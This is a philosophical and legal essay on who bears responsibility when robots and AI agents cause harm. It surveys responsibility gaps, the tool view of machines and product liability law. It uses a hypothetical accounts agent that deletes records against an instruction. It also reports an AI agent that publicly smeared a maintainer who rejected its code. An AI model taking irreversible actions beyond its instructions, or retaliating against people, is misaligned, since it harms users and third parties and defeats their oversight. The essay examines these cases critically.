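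Their fifth rule requires that people can find out who is responsible for any robot. In Britain, cars have a registered keeper but dogs do not, and the group thought the car register was the better model. They accepted that a designer and a user might share fault when a robot malfunctions, but insisted that the robot itself "is never legally responsible for anything".

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the government feared the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants themselves raised the point about responsibility. They had all seen how easily people become confused about charismatic machines, and worried that companies and governments could exploit this confusion by presenting a robot as responsible for human lives.

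Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, pointed out that if humans are responsible and robots are not, replacing a person with a robot removes a responsible agent. In one of Bryson's own examples, a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The ticket machine has replaced the person who would have taken responsibility on the spot, even though nobody called it a moral agent.

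Bryson has since said that some tasks call for a different kind of AI, or none. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), she argues that a judge cannot base a decision on a generative system's approximation of past cases, and that the right kind of AI for a task depends partly on how essential human responsibility is to that task. This version of the tool view also limits where people may use AI.

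### Are machines only tools?

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argued that computers cannot be moral agents. She concluded that their behaviour meets four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency, but that they fail the other because they have no mental states. Even if someone chose to describe their internal states as mental, she argued, computers would still lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

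But Johnson did not think computer systems were morally neutral, and she called them moral entities, though not moral agents. Like a falling rock, a running computer behaves as it must, but people created and deployed it intentionally, and it has a kind of intentionality that natural objects lack. If accounting software deletes old files without asking, its design reflects a choice about other people's data, and the files' owner can criticise that choice without thinking that the software wronged her.

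The argument's weak point is its appeal to freedom. If freedom means exemption from causes, people may not have it either. If it means choosing in light of one's beliefs and moral attitudes, as Strawson thought, we have to examine the machine to see whether it does that. The fact that people made the machine is not enough to show that it is a mere tool, since children also exist because of human decisions, and their parents and teachers shape many of their goals.

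Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objected to the word "just" in the principles. He accepted that robots are tools with many uses, but thought the group had slipped from describing most current robots to stating what robots must be. A tool can also belong to another category. A companion is usually a person or animal with whom one has a reciprocal emotional bond, and Prescott argued that a robot might be both a tool and a companion. Scientists still dispute what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so he saw no reason to rule out in advance that machines could have them. He expected future robots to combine features of tools with psychological capacities, and called them *liminal*, neither alive as organisms are nor simply mechanical.

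In her account of the principles, Bryson wrote that they "do not seek to determine what is possible" but recommend ways of fitting robots into existing law. This answers Prescott's charge, but it also means that the principles are not evidence that machines are only tools. And as Prescott noted, the group worded its claims about the nature of robots as descriptions of what they "are", not what they should be, which is odd if it meant those claims as recommendations.

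Gunkel argues that the instrumental theory fits learning machines badly. He draws on a distinction found in Marx between a tool that a worker uses and a machine that does the worker's job. A self-driving car is a machine in this sense because it replaces the driver. Learning adds a further difficulty, because engineers deliberately build some systems to do things the engineers cannot predict. One of the creators of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, said that his team had no idea what moves it would come up with. Gunkel concludes only that "instrument" is a poor description of AlphaGo, not that AlphaGo is a moral agent.

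Bryson (2025) complains that people discuss responsibility gaps as though AI were a newly discovered species, when it is a technology that people can design and use well or badly. She has a point, since releasing an unpredictable system is a decision, and a company can make it recklessly. Unpredictability is therefore a stronger argument against calling a system a "tool" than against holding its makers responsible, although it may sometimes leave nobody who can fairly be blamed.

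Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, places artificial systems in a separate category between the two. She thinks a system's degree of agency depends on how intelligent it is and how far it operates without outside intervention. A chess program, for example, picks out the relevant information, works out which moves are permissible and selects the most promising. Its programmers do not choose the moves, and most of them would lose to it. She grants that the software determines every move, but she thinks people would still be agents even if the laws of nature determined everything they did.

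Misselhorn also thinks that some machines can be moral agents in a limited, functional sense. One of her examples is a chatbot meant to recognise when someone is in a mental crisis and offer help. Such a system processes morally relevant information and applies a norm to it. She considers agency without responsibility the central feature of AI. In her view, the chatbot is not responsible for what it does because it lacks consciousness, free will and intentionality.

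Her category depends on human beings more than it first appears to. She says that if humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, the chatbot would stop being a moral agent because nobody would be left to interpret its output, though the last surviving human would still be a moral agent. A defender of the tool view could reply that something whose moral status depends entirely on its users' interpretations is still rather like a tool.

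Even so, Misselhorn shows how someone can deny that a machine is only a tool without blaming it. The accounts agent may really have selected the deletion from several options, as a chess program selects a move, and the owner's resentment could still be misplaced. Defenders of the tool view therefore don't have to claim that a machine is only a tool. They have to show that it lacks whatever makes an agent blameworthy, and the fact that people made it or own it is not enough to show that.

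### Should engineers keep machines as tools?

The ownership argument better supports the claim about design. If people will own whatever they manufacture, and owning a person is wrong, then they should not manufacture persons. This argument does not depend on what today's machines are like. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson says that societies have to decide the proper moral place of AI and cannot discover it, because they construct both their machines and their ethics.

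One difficulty is that some of the work people want from robots may require human-level intelligence, and a machine that intelligent might be something nobody should own. Bryson answers that intelligence, in the sense of connecting perception to action, does not by itself make something a moral subject. Another difficulty is that engineers could unknowingly build a robot that suffers, a warning Prescott cites from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A rule against making such machines helps only if engineers can tell when they have made one.

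The argument is also less relevant to blame than it seems. It gives a reason not to build moral patients, which people could wrong, but the owner wants to know whether her agent is a moral agent, which could wrong her. In 2010 Bryson conflated the two, using "moral agency" to mean being owed obligations. Backing up a machine's memory removes one reason to rescue it from a fire, but doesn't stop it from acting recklessly.

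In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) defines responsibility as a property that a society's moral agents assign to one another to uphold that society, which implies that they are peers. She argues that machines that can be copied and replaced are not peers, even if they can know and follow the law, because they are not unique and vulnerable as people are. She puts intelligent legal systems in the same category as shell companies.

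But if people assign responsibility in order to uphold their society, they could presumably assign it to machines too if that helped. Bryson needs a reason to think that holding machines responsible would serve this purpose badly, and the worry about scapegoats is one.

### Would blaming the machine let its makers escape?

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr objects to public figures who imply that AI is responsible for what it produces. He argues that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool, built by people with clear and often corporate interests. He also argues that humanising AI makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility.

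Wasserziehr's point is better read as a prediction that people who blame the machine will pay less attention to its makers than as a claim that makers become less blameworthy once people regard the machine as an agent. That claim is false, as Bryson's own example of Abu Ghraib shows. Experiments on how people divide blame between machines and humans give the prediction only mixed support. A more direct test would be to describe the same machine to some people as an agent and to others as a tool, and compare how much each group blames the company.

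Makers can also escape blame by calling the machine a tool. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting racist messages within a day of its release. A spokesperson first pointed to users who had coordinated to abuse it, as a knife manufacturer might point to the attacker after a stabbing. A senior executive then apologised for the tweets and promised to anticipate malicious intent better, but distanced Microsoft from them by saying that they did not represent what the company stood for, much as Wasserziehr would expect. The vendor of the accounts agent could also treat its product as a tool, telling the owner that it did what its permissions allowed and that operators are normally at fault for the damage their tools cause.

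Johnson's account is more useful here than the word "tool" because it draws attention to the purposes people built into the machine. The owner can say that the agent deleted the records and still blame the vendor for shipping it without a confirmation step. Wasserziehr's worry is a good reason to name the people involved whenever a machine causes harm, but a weaker reason to refuse to describe the machine as an agent.

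It is an even weaker reason to call machines tools *whatever they are like*. Prescott considers the possibility that robots acquire significant capacities, such as the ability to suffer, while people still see them as tools. Telling people that robots are tools would then conceal a wrong. Bryson does not defend calling them tools in that case. Her case against letting people think their robots are persons assumes that the robots are not persons, and the principles require that a robot's machine nature be transparent. She has written that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, telling people about the change would still satisfy that rule.

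The policy might not work either. Prescott describes a well-known 1944 experiment in which people watched simple shapes moving on a screen and saw them as living beings with intentions, though they could hardly have been deceived about what the shapes were. Wasserziehr recalls an online attendee at a workshop who introduced herself as having an "AI boyfriend" and grew hostile, evidently unpersuaded, when the speakers doubted that current AI is conscious.

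### Sheepdogs and bookkeepers

AI agents are harder to describe as mere tools than the robots of 2010 were. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a library of programming code. He rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then researched him and published an article on its blog accusing him of prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later contacted him, but anonymously. With a register of the kind the British group proposed in 2011, Shambaugh could have looked up whom to complain to.

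A hammer's user chooses the goal and every blow. When someone gives a software agent a task to do overnight, they choose the goal and perhaps some limits, but the software selects the steps, and nobody approves most of them individually. Whether such an agent is a tool depends on the definition. It is not one if a tool must be something whose user directs each movement, but it is if a tool is an artefact that people own and make for their own purposes, even when it serves those purposes badly.

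The historian Yuval Harari claims that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) calls this way of thinking erroneous but increasingly dominant. Something can be both an agent and a tool. In her chapter, Bryson calls a robot both "an agent, an actor" and a tool, and she later pointed out that chemists speak of chemical agents. Calling a machine an agent or a tool doesn't settle whether it can deserve blame.

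Robots may be more like working animals than tools. Kate Darling, in *The New Breed*, compares robots with the animals people have long worked alongside. According to Grow by Ginkgo (2022), she thinks that comparing robots with people causes needless panic and keeps people from noticing the harms robots could really do. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) gives the example of a sheepdog, which is both a family pet and a farmyard helper. A sheepdog perceives things for itself, responds to training and works out of its owner's reach. If it injures a neighbour's lamb, people ask what the farmer should have done, and few accuse the dog of wronging anybody. Similarly, a robot's behaviour could in some sense be its own while people remained responsible for it.

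Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals share some traits but find the analogy misleading on moral status and legal liability. According to the University of Bergen's summary of the paper, animals suffer and robots do not. This is a good reason not to give robots the protections animals have. It matters less to the question of blame, because a sheepdog's ability to suffer is not people's reason for excusing it.

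In its daily work, the accounts agent is more like a bookkeeper than a sheepdog. It receives written instructions, has access to confidential records and uses some discretion. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers with people who act on behalf of others. Leaving aside how the law should treat such systems, this comparison raises practical questions for the owner that a comparison with a sheepdog would not. She can ask whether she limited the agent's authority, checked its work, and required approval before it did anything irreversible.

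But the owner can also resent a bookkeeper, who agreed to do the job, could have refused an instruction, and may lose his wages or his good name. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) similarly criticise calling AI systems "co-workers", arguing that collaboration assumes the parties have, or behave as if they have, similar status. Calling the agent an employee in this fuller sense assumes that it can be at fault, which is what the owner is trying to find out.

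The comparison with a bookkeeper is therefore more useful for deciding how to delegate work to an AI agent, and the comparison with a sheepdog for assigning blame, at least until someone shows that the agent has the relevant kind of will. But farmers know roughly what sheepdogs do, whereas Bryson describes ordinary users handing passwords and credit cards to AI systems that "no one has validated". A farmer who left an unknown animal with the sheep overnight would be more to blame than one whose trained dog misbehaved.

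## Who answers when an autonomous machine does harm?

So far, the owner of the accounts agent has had several people to blame, including herself. Suppose instead that everyone had been careful. The vendor tested the agent for months and told buyers about its known faults. The employee gave the agent only the access its work required, and the owner backed up her records every Friday. On a Thursday night the agent deletes the records anyway, through a combination of steps that nobody had seen it take before, and the owner loses nearly a week of customer orders. In this version, it is hard to find anyone who did something wrong.

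Philosophers have discussed cases like this since Matthias published *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines, arguing that a manual transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what a device will do in normal use. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not explode in normal use. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagined a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

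Matthias argued that machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, an office tower's lift system, which adjusts itself to the building's traffic, leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted what it would do. In another example, a robotic pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, runs into a small child and injures him.

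He described the loss of control as gradual. A conventional programmer writes every line of a program and can find and correct a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. If a system learns by trial and error while in use, mistakes are part of how it improves, and it may soon differ from the system its makers tested. An autonomous agent also works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene. The accounts agent has several of these features. Even if it learned nothing after its release, what it did that night depended partly on files its makers had never seen.

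### The responsibility-gap argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons. Matthias had dealt with the people around the machine, whereas Sparrow also argued that the machine itself cannot be responsible. Their combined reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
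2. Some autonomous machines do harm that none of the people who made, sold, deployed or supervised them could control or foresee to that extent.
3. The machines are not fit to bear responsibility themselves.
4. So for some harms, there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

Matthias concluded that a society must either give up autonomous machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a way for its moral practice and laws to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use them, arguing that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He wrote that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and the reasons for them.

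Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in war for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He objected to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he thought anti-personnel mines did this. Whether his objection applies to autonomous weapons depends on whether the officer who sends them is responsible for the killings that go as planned. If so, only the exceptions leave nobody responsible. In any case, a business does not have to meet the conditions of a just war, so the owner could accept all four steps of the argument and still reasonably go on using software agents.

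### How much control does responsibility require?

The lift's makers could not have known that it would keep the executive waiting so long that day, but they did know that a lift which learns by trial and error will sometimes perform badly. Matthias allowed in a footnote that they might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the danger, though he treated this as a separate matter. He also thought that statistics about a lift's usual performance did not help to settle responsibility, because they do not guarantee that it will make no errors.

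Blame normally requires less foresight than this. A man who drives home drunk does not know whether he will hit anyone, but we still blame him if he kills a pedestrian, because he took a serious risk that he had no right to take. In the original version of the deletion, the owner can blame the vendor on similar grounds, because it sold an agent that could erase records without a confirmation step. She cannot do so in the careful version, where the vendor had disclosed the risks it knew of and the remaining risks were small.

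Sometimes a machine's design makes a harm foreseeable. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former soldier who led a sniper team in Afghanistan. A small girl sent by the Taliban as a scout spotted the team, and the men had to flee. Scharre says that the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it, and he thinks it would have been immoral. Goetze asks who would answer for her death if autonomous drones had been there instead and had shot her. If the designers had built the drones to follow only the laws of war, they could hardly claim that the killing was beyond their control. A responsibility gap is more plausible in another of Goetze's examples, where the drones mistake a village for an enemy compound and kill a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie.

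People can also be responsible for harm they did not foresee if they *should* have foreseen it, but philosophers disagree about when. Goetze contrasts two views. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks it can be enough that the ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. An engineer at the vendor might never have considered that the agent could delete the records. If that was because she skipped a safety review that she knew she ought to do, both philosophers could blame her. If it was because she is the sort of person who doesn't think about customers, only Sher could. On a view as demanding as Zimmerman's, thoughtless people will often do harm without being to blame for it, whether or not they use machines.

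### Does the machine's choice relieve people of responsibility?

Kneer and Christen's bombing story is based on a thought experiment by Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers. The weapon makes no targeting error and has reasons for killing them, such as that guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden. Sparrow asked who should be put on trial. If the programmers warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. Sparrow also argued that if the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its decisions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after they have left home.

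The commanding officer looks like a better candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that shells may land in the wrong place, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agreed that the same reasoning might apply to an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" only meant unpredictable. But he thought a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because orders influence its choices without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for what it chooses.

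That leaves the weapon itself. Sparrow thought that we cannot hold a thing responsible unless we can imagine punishing it, and that nothing done to a machine would be punishment unless the machine could suffer. Some philosophers are more open to machines bearing responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, mentions Daniel Tigard, who suggests that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines, and Christian List, who compares certain AI systems to organised groups that can be responsible as groups. If either is right, there will be fewer responsibility gaps, though a victim may get little from a machine that owns nothing and cannot make amends.

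Even if no machine can be responsible, a machine's choice probably does not excuse its users. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to answer for them. He thought machines could easily end up in the same position, and found it difficult to imagine them leaving it.

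The comparison weakens his argument. When a competent adult makes a free choice, she plausibly takes over responsibility from those who influenced her, which is why parents do not usually answer for their grown-up children. A ten-year-old boy cannot take over responsibility, so the commander who gave him a rifle is just as much to blame for the people he shoots, even if the boy chose them himself. If an autonomous weapon cannot be responsible either, its choice of target does not transfer responsibility away from the officer.

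Sparrow relied on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This principle is questionable even when the agent is a human adult. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for what others do under their supervision and direction, and that the same is true of machines, even though the supervisor does not directly control each act.

Sparrow could reply that it would still be unjust to convict the officer of a massacre that he neither ordered nor had reason to expect. That seems right, but the officer is excused because he could not have foreseen the massacre. He might still be to blame for sending out a weapon he knew too little about, and so might the people who approved it for use. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues along these lines that the military chain of command already distributes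 responsibility among many people, so Sparrow was wrong to conclude that nobody could answer for an autonomous weapon.

The vendor of the accounts agent likewise can't defend itself by saying "the agent decided to do it" unless the agent can take the blame. Like a maker of brakes or candles, the vendor needs to show that it took proper care and had no reason to expect what happened.

### Nobody, or too many people?

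The vendor may employ hundreds of people. Goetze thinks that large organisations dilute responsibility, because many teams contribute to a system and it is hard to justify singling out any of them. The developers might also blame the executives who approved the product, the executives might blame the customer who bought it, and the customer might blame the employee who switched it on. Goetze warns that computing professionals may exploit this confusion by accepting praise for their inventions while deflecting demands to repair the damage.

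However, responsibility does not have to shrink when more people share it. If two guards each leave a warehouse door unlocked because they expect the other to check it, neither can claim to be only half to blame. The people who judged the bombing in Kneer and Christen's experiment may have divided a fixed total of responsibility between the pilot and the general, but people need not reason that way. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an *abundance* of responsibility, in which many agents are responsible for the harm. He agrees that AI poses a serious challenge, but thinks "gap" is the wrong word for it.

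To a victim, an abundance of responsible people can look like a gap, since in both cases nobody may come forward. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Such a distinction would help the owner. She may be unable to find out who was at fault, or the people who should have controlled the agent may have been unable to, and both problems differ from there being nobody to blame. If the vendor gives her the agent's logs, she may be able to identify a culprit, but only if someone failed to take proper care.

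In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the reasoning, if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and blaming the machine would not be appropriate, nothing is missing, because we had no good reason to demand a culprit. As far as blame goes, this seems right about the careful version of the deletion. Nobody speaks of a gap when lightning destroys a server, and Matthias himself was content to let society absorb the loss of the Mars vehicle.

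But the owner may want more than someone to blame. Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguished five possible gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain it publicly, nobody to blame, nobody to pay damages, nobody with a duty to prevent the next one, and nobody working to become ready to take responsibility for what machines do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the gap as a set of problems. After the careful deletion, there may be nobody who can properly be blamed, but the vendor can still explain what went wrong, pay for the lost orders and try to prevent a repetition. Being blameless does not by itself entitle the vendor to refuse.

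### Taking responsibility without being to blame

People often make amends for things that were not their fault. If a small boy breaks a neighbour's window, his father will normally apologise and offer to pay, even if he was watching the boy as closely as anyone could expect. He could correctly say that he was not to blame, but the neighbour would think less of him if he did nothing more.

Goetze argues that computing professionals have a comparable duty towards the people whom their systems harm. They may not be blameworthy, but they ought to take responsibility for the harm because their own agency is specially connected to the systems they develop, a connection Goetze calls *moral entanglement*. Goetze prefers this approach to four others: creating a legal liability scheme, devising a new theory of responsibility, blaming the machine, and enforcing professional standards. These seem to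 Goetze like arbitrary workarounds, whereas entanglement draws on moral norms that people already have, though vaguely. A customer who gets her money back may not care which approach led to the refund, but she may care about the apology, because one given only to comply with a rule is worth less than one from people who think they owe it.

How far the duty extends is harder to settle. An engineer who wrote one component and left the company two years ago has some connection with the deletion, and so does the owner, who chose the agent and set it to work. It seems reasonable to expect more from people who did more to shape the agent and who profit from it, and more from the company than from any one employee.

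Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything that happens in a military conflict. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. The relatives of the dead would then know whom to hold responsible, and a general who had to sign would have a strong motive to ask how well the weapon had been tested. Holding him responsible would also be less unfair, since he could have refused. But signing cannot make him guilty of a massacre, just as a woman who volunteers to go to prison in her brother's place does not become guilty of his crime.

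Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, discusses a more limited proposal by the philosopher Elinor Mason. Mason thinks people can become responsible for something they did not fully control, such as acting on a hidden bias, by taking responsibility for it. She does not regard this as a moral duty, and she limits it to a person's own actions. The deletion was not straightforwardly the vendor's own action, so her proposal would need extending to cover it, and even then the vendor could decline to take responsibility.

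### The person nearest the machine

Responsibility can also fall on someone who never offered to take it. When the owner starts asking questions, the employee is the easiest person to find because his name is on the permissions. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

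Sparrow saw this danger for officers and, in a less obvious form, for pilots. He described research on a cockpit system that would interpret radar and other data for a fighter pilot and show nearby objects as icons, marked as probable friends or probable enemies. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but would have only moments to do so and would depend on the system to identify the target. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the information was wrong.

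Putting a person in charge does not close a responsibility gap if that person cannot supervise the machine. Matthias thought human supervision was often impossible, because the machine either has better information than its supervisor or works too fast, as with a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He rejected the idea of having an expert check every result of an automatic lung-cancer test, because the test was meant for places where no expert was available. Sparrow expected armies to abandon human approval even where it was possible, because weapons that wait for it would be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not.

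Suppose the accounts agent asks the employee to approve four hundred actions a night, and he has time to read only ten. His approval lets the vendor blame him but does almost nothing to protect the owner. If the agent instead asked him only about steps that nobody could undo, described each one plainly and waited for an answer, the owner could fairly blame him for approving the deletion without reading the request.

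Kneer and Christen's respondents held a general more responsible when he sent a machine than when he sent a human pilot. We would expect this if people shift blame to the nearest human, but it does not show that the respondents were unfair to him. A general who replaces a trained pilot with a machine has made a further decision, and he may deserve more blame for it.

### Should some gaps stay open?

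Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He observes that almost everyone in this debate assumes such gaps would be bad, because they regard responsibility as good. His argument concerns what he calls *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. For example, a doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. Danaher thinks she may reasonably feel she has failed someone, even if she tells herself that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, or that she should save the younger patient because that will probably save more years of life. In his view, neither thought removes the conflict.

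Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, hand it over to someone else, or make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences. If they hand it to another person, that person has to carry the burden. Danaher argues that handing it to a machine can reduce this burden, but only if we accept that in some cases nobody will be responsible for the decision.

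Danaher does not claim that all responsibility gaps are welcome, and his argument does not cover the deleted records, because the agent faced no conflict between obligations when it erased them. Even in a hospital, somebody has to decide how the machine ranks the patients, so people may still face the tragic choice, only earlier. Danaher admits that some systems make the burden of tragic choice heavier. A programmer who decides in advance whom a car will hit in an unavoidable crash has months to think and decides for thousands of cars at once, so he cannot offer a driver's excuse that he had only half a second to react.

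Gogoshin also accepts that gaps arise, but denies that machines make matters significantly worse. Gogoshin argues that the practice of blaming people is already deeply flawed and often does harm, and that its benefits, such as responsible behaviour and fewer injuries, do not depend on anyone deserving blame. Gogoshin also reports the philosopher Königs's reply to the worry about a retribution gap, which is that sanctions with purely forward-looking aims could satisfy the public's desire for justice.

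This is fairly persuasive for the deleted records. The owner's orders will be safer next month if the vendor repairs the agent, whether or not anyone at the vendor feels guilty. But a repaired weapon and a fine might not satisfy someone whose brother was among the surrendering soldiers. Whether they would depends on how people actually react, which philosophers cannot settle by argument.

### The victim's second injury

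The owner also has to make sense of what happened to her. Rebera argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) that people do this partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more about whoever harmed them. For example, a person who works out whether to go on resenting the man who trod on her hand also works out whether it was an accident or an insult.

Rebera thinks AI agents can disrupt this process and so injure the victim a second time. He calls this second injury a *hermeneutic* harm because it affects the victim's ability to interpret what happened. In the careful version of the deletion, the owner reads the agent's apology and resents it, then remembers that the agent is software and feels foolish. She turns to the vendor, which can prove it took every reasonable precaution, and then to the employee, who followed the instructions he had. She gives up her resentment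 each time, but she still does not know whether the agent ignored her or merely malfunctioned.

According to Rebera, this can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real. If Tigard is right that there is nobody to resent, the owner may not know it or may be unable to believe it. If Kiener is right that many people are responsible, she may not know which of them to resent, or for what. But Rebera's claim is about how people come to terms with harm, and it does not establish how many victims of AI systems suffer in this way or how badly. Researchers could find out by interviewing victims.

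It also needs to explain why having nobody to resent should be harder for victims of AI than for victims of floods. One possible answer is that a flood doesn't seem to have had a choice. The agent acted against an instruction and then produced a message about its own fault, so it is much harder for the owner to treat the loss as bad luck.

If Rebera is right, a vendor can do something about this second injury even when it is not to blame for the first. Sparrow thought that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and the owner has a similar but smaller claim. A named person at the company, whom she could telephone, could tell her what the agent did, why nobody had expected it and what will change. She could then regard the deletion as an accident, if it was one. The apology the agent wrote overnight may have the opposite effect, because it encourages her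 to forgive the agent before anyone has established that there was anything in it to resent.

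## How does the law assign fault when a machine is involved?

A court can order someone to pay for the owner's lost records without deciding whether she is right to resent anyone. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, can make a person or company pay under the rules of negligence, strict product liability or an employer's liability for its employees. None of these requires the court to find the machine at fault, and strict product liability doesn't require it to find any person at fault either.

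### Carelessness, defects and employees

People are liable in *negligence* when they fail to take reasonable care and the failure causes harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving AI, and taught them three tests: whether a careful person would have acted differently, whether that would have prevented the harm, and whether the harm was foreseeable. For example, a surgeon is negligent by all three tests if he operates without washing his hands and the patient dies of an infection that washing would have prevented.

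In the original version of the deletion, the owner can make a similar case against the vendor. A careful company would have made the agent ask before erasing records, which would probably have saved them, and the risk was foreseeable. The vendor can't defend itself by saying its engineers never thought of the risk, because the test is what reasonable observers could foresee. The law is closer here to Sher, who would blame a thoughtless engineer, than to Zimmerman, who would not. But the owner's last backup was three months old, and a court may reduce her compensation for this carelessness. In the careful version, her claim fails because everyone took reasonable care.

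Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Nguyen and colleagues quote Justice Roger Traynor, who argued in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among the public. This is a reason to make the manufacturer pay whether or not it deserves blame. The owner would still have to show that the agent was defective, and a failure on one night after months of successful tests may not be enough. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, so she would also have to persuade an American court that existing product law covers the agent.

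An employer is liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If the owner's customers sue over their lost orders, her firm will be responsible for the carelessness of the employee who set the agent's permissions too loosely.

Some legal scholars want to treat an AI system like an employee of the company that deploys it. Nguyen and colleagues think this could discourage companies from replacing staff with machines, because a company couldn't escape liability by pointing to a machine's "autonomy", just as it can't by pointing to an employee's. A business owner whose records were deleted by an AI system might then win a claim even if the company that deployed it had been careful. If a human bookkeeper deleted records against a clear instruction, he would be at fault, and his employer would have to pay however well it had trained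 him.

But an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, and in law a machine cannot commit one, so the court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. It would also have to decide whose employee the agent was. The vendor built it, but it was working on the owner's accounts under her instructions. If it counts as her employee, that strengthens her customers' claim against her but doesn't help her own claim against the vendor.

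### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and extends strict liability to software. It covers software that runs in the cloud or on a customer's device, and an AI company counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this date from the 9 December in the published text.

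Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account its ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the rules, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A company cannot make a dangerous product safe by listing its possible side effects.

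This deals fairly directly with Matthias's robotic pet, which learned to gallop and injured a child. Its maker could not escape liability just because the pet had taught itself. It might still try the *development risk defence*, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it, except for genetic engineering, so the child's parents might win in Finland but lose in Germany.

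The directive also helps people who cannot explain how a complex system failed. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

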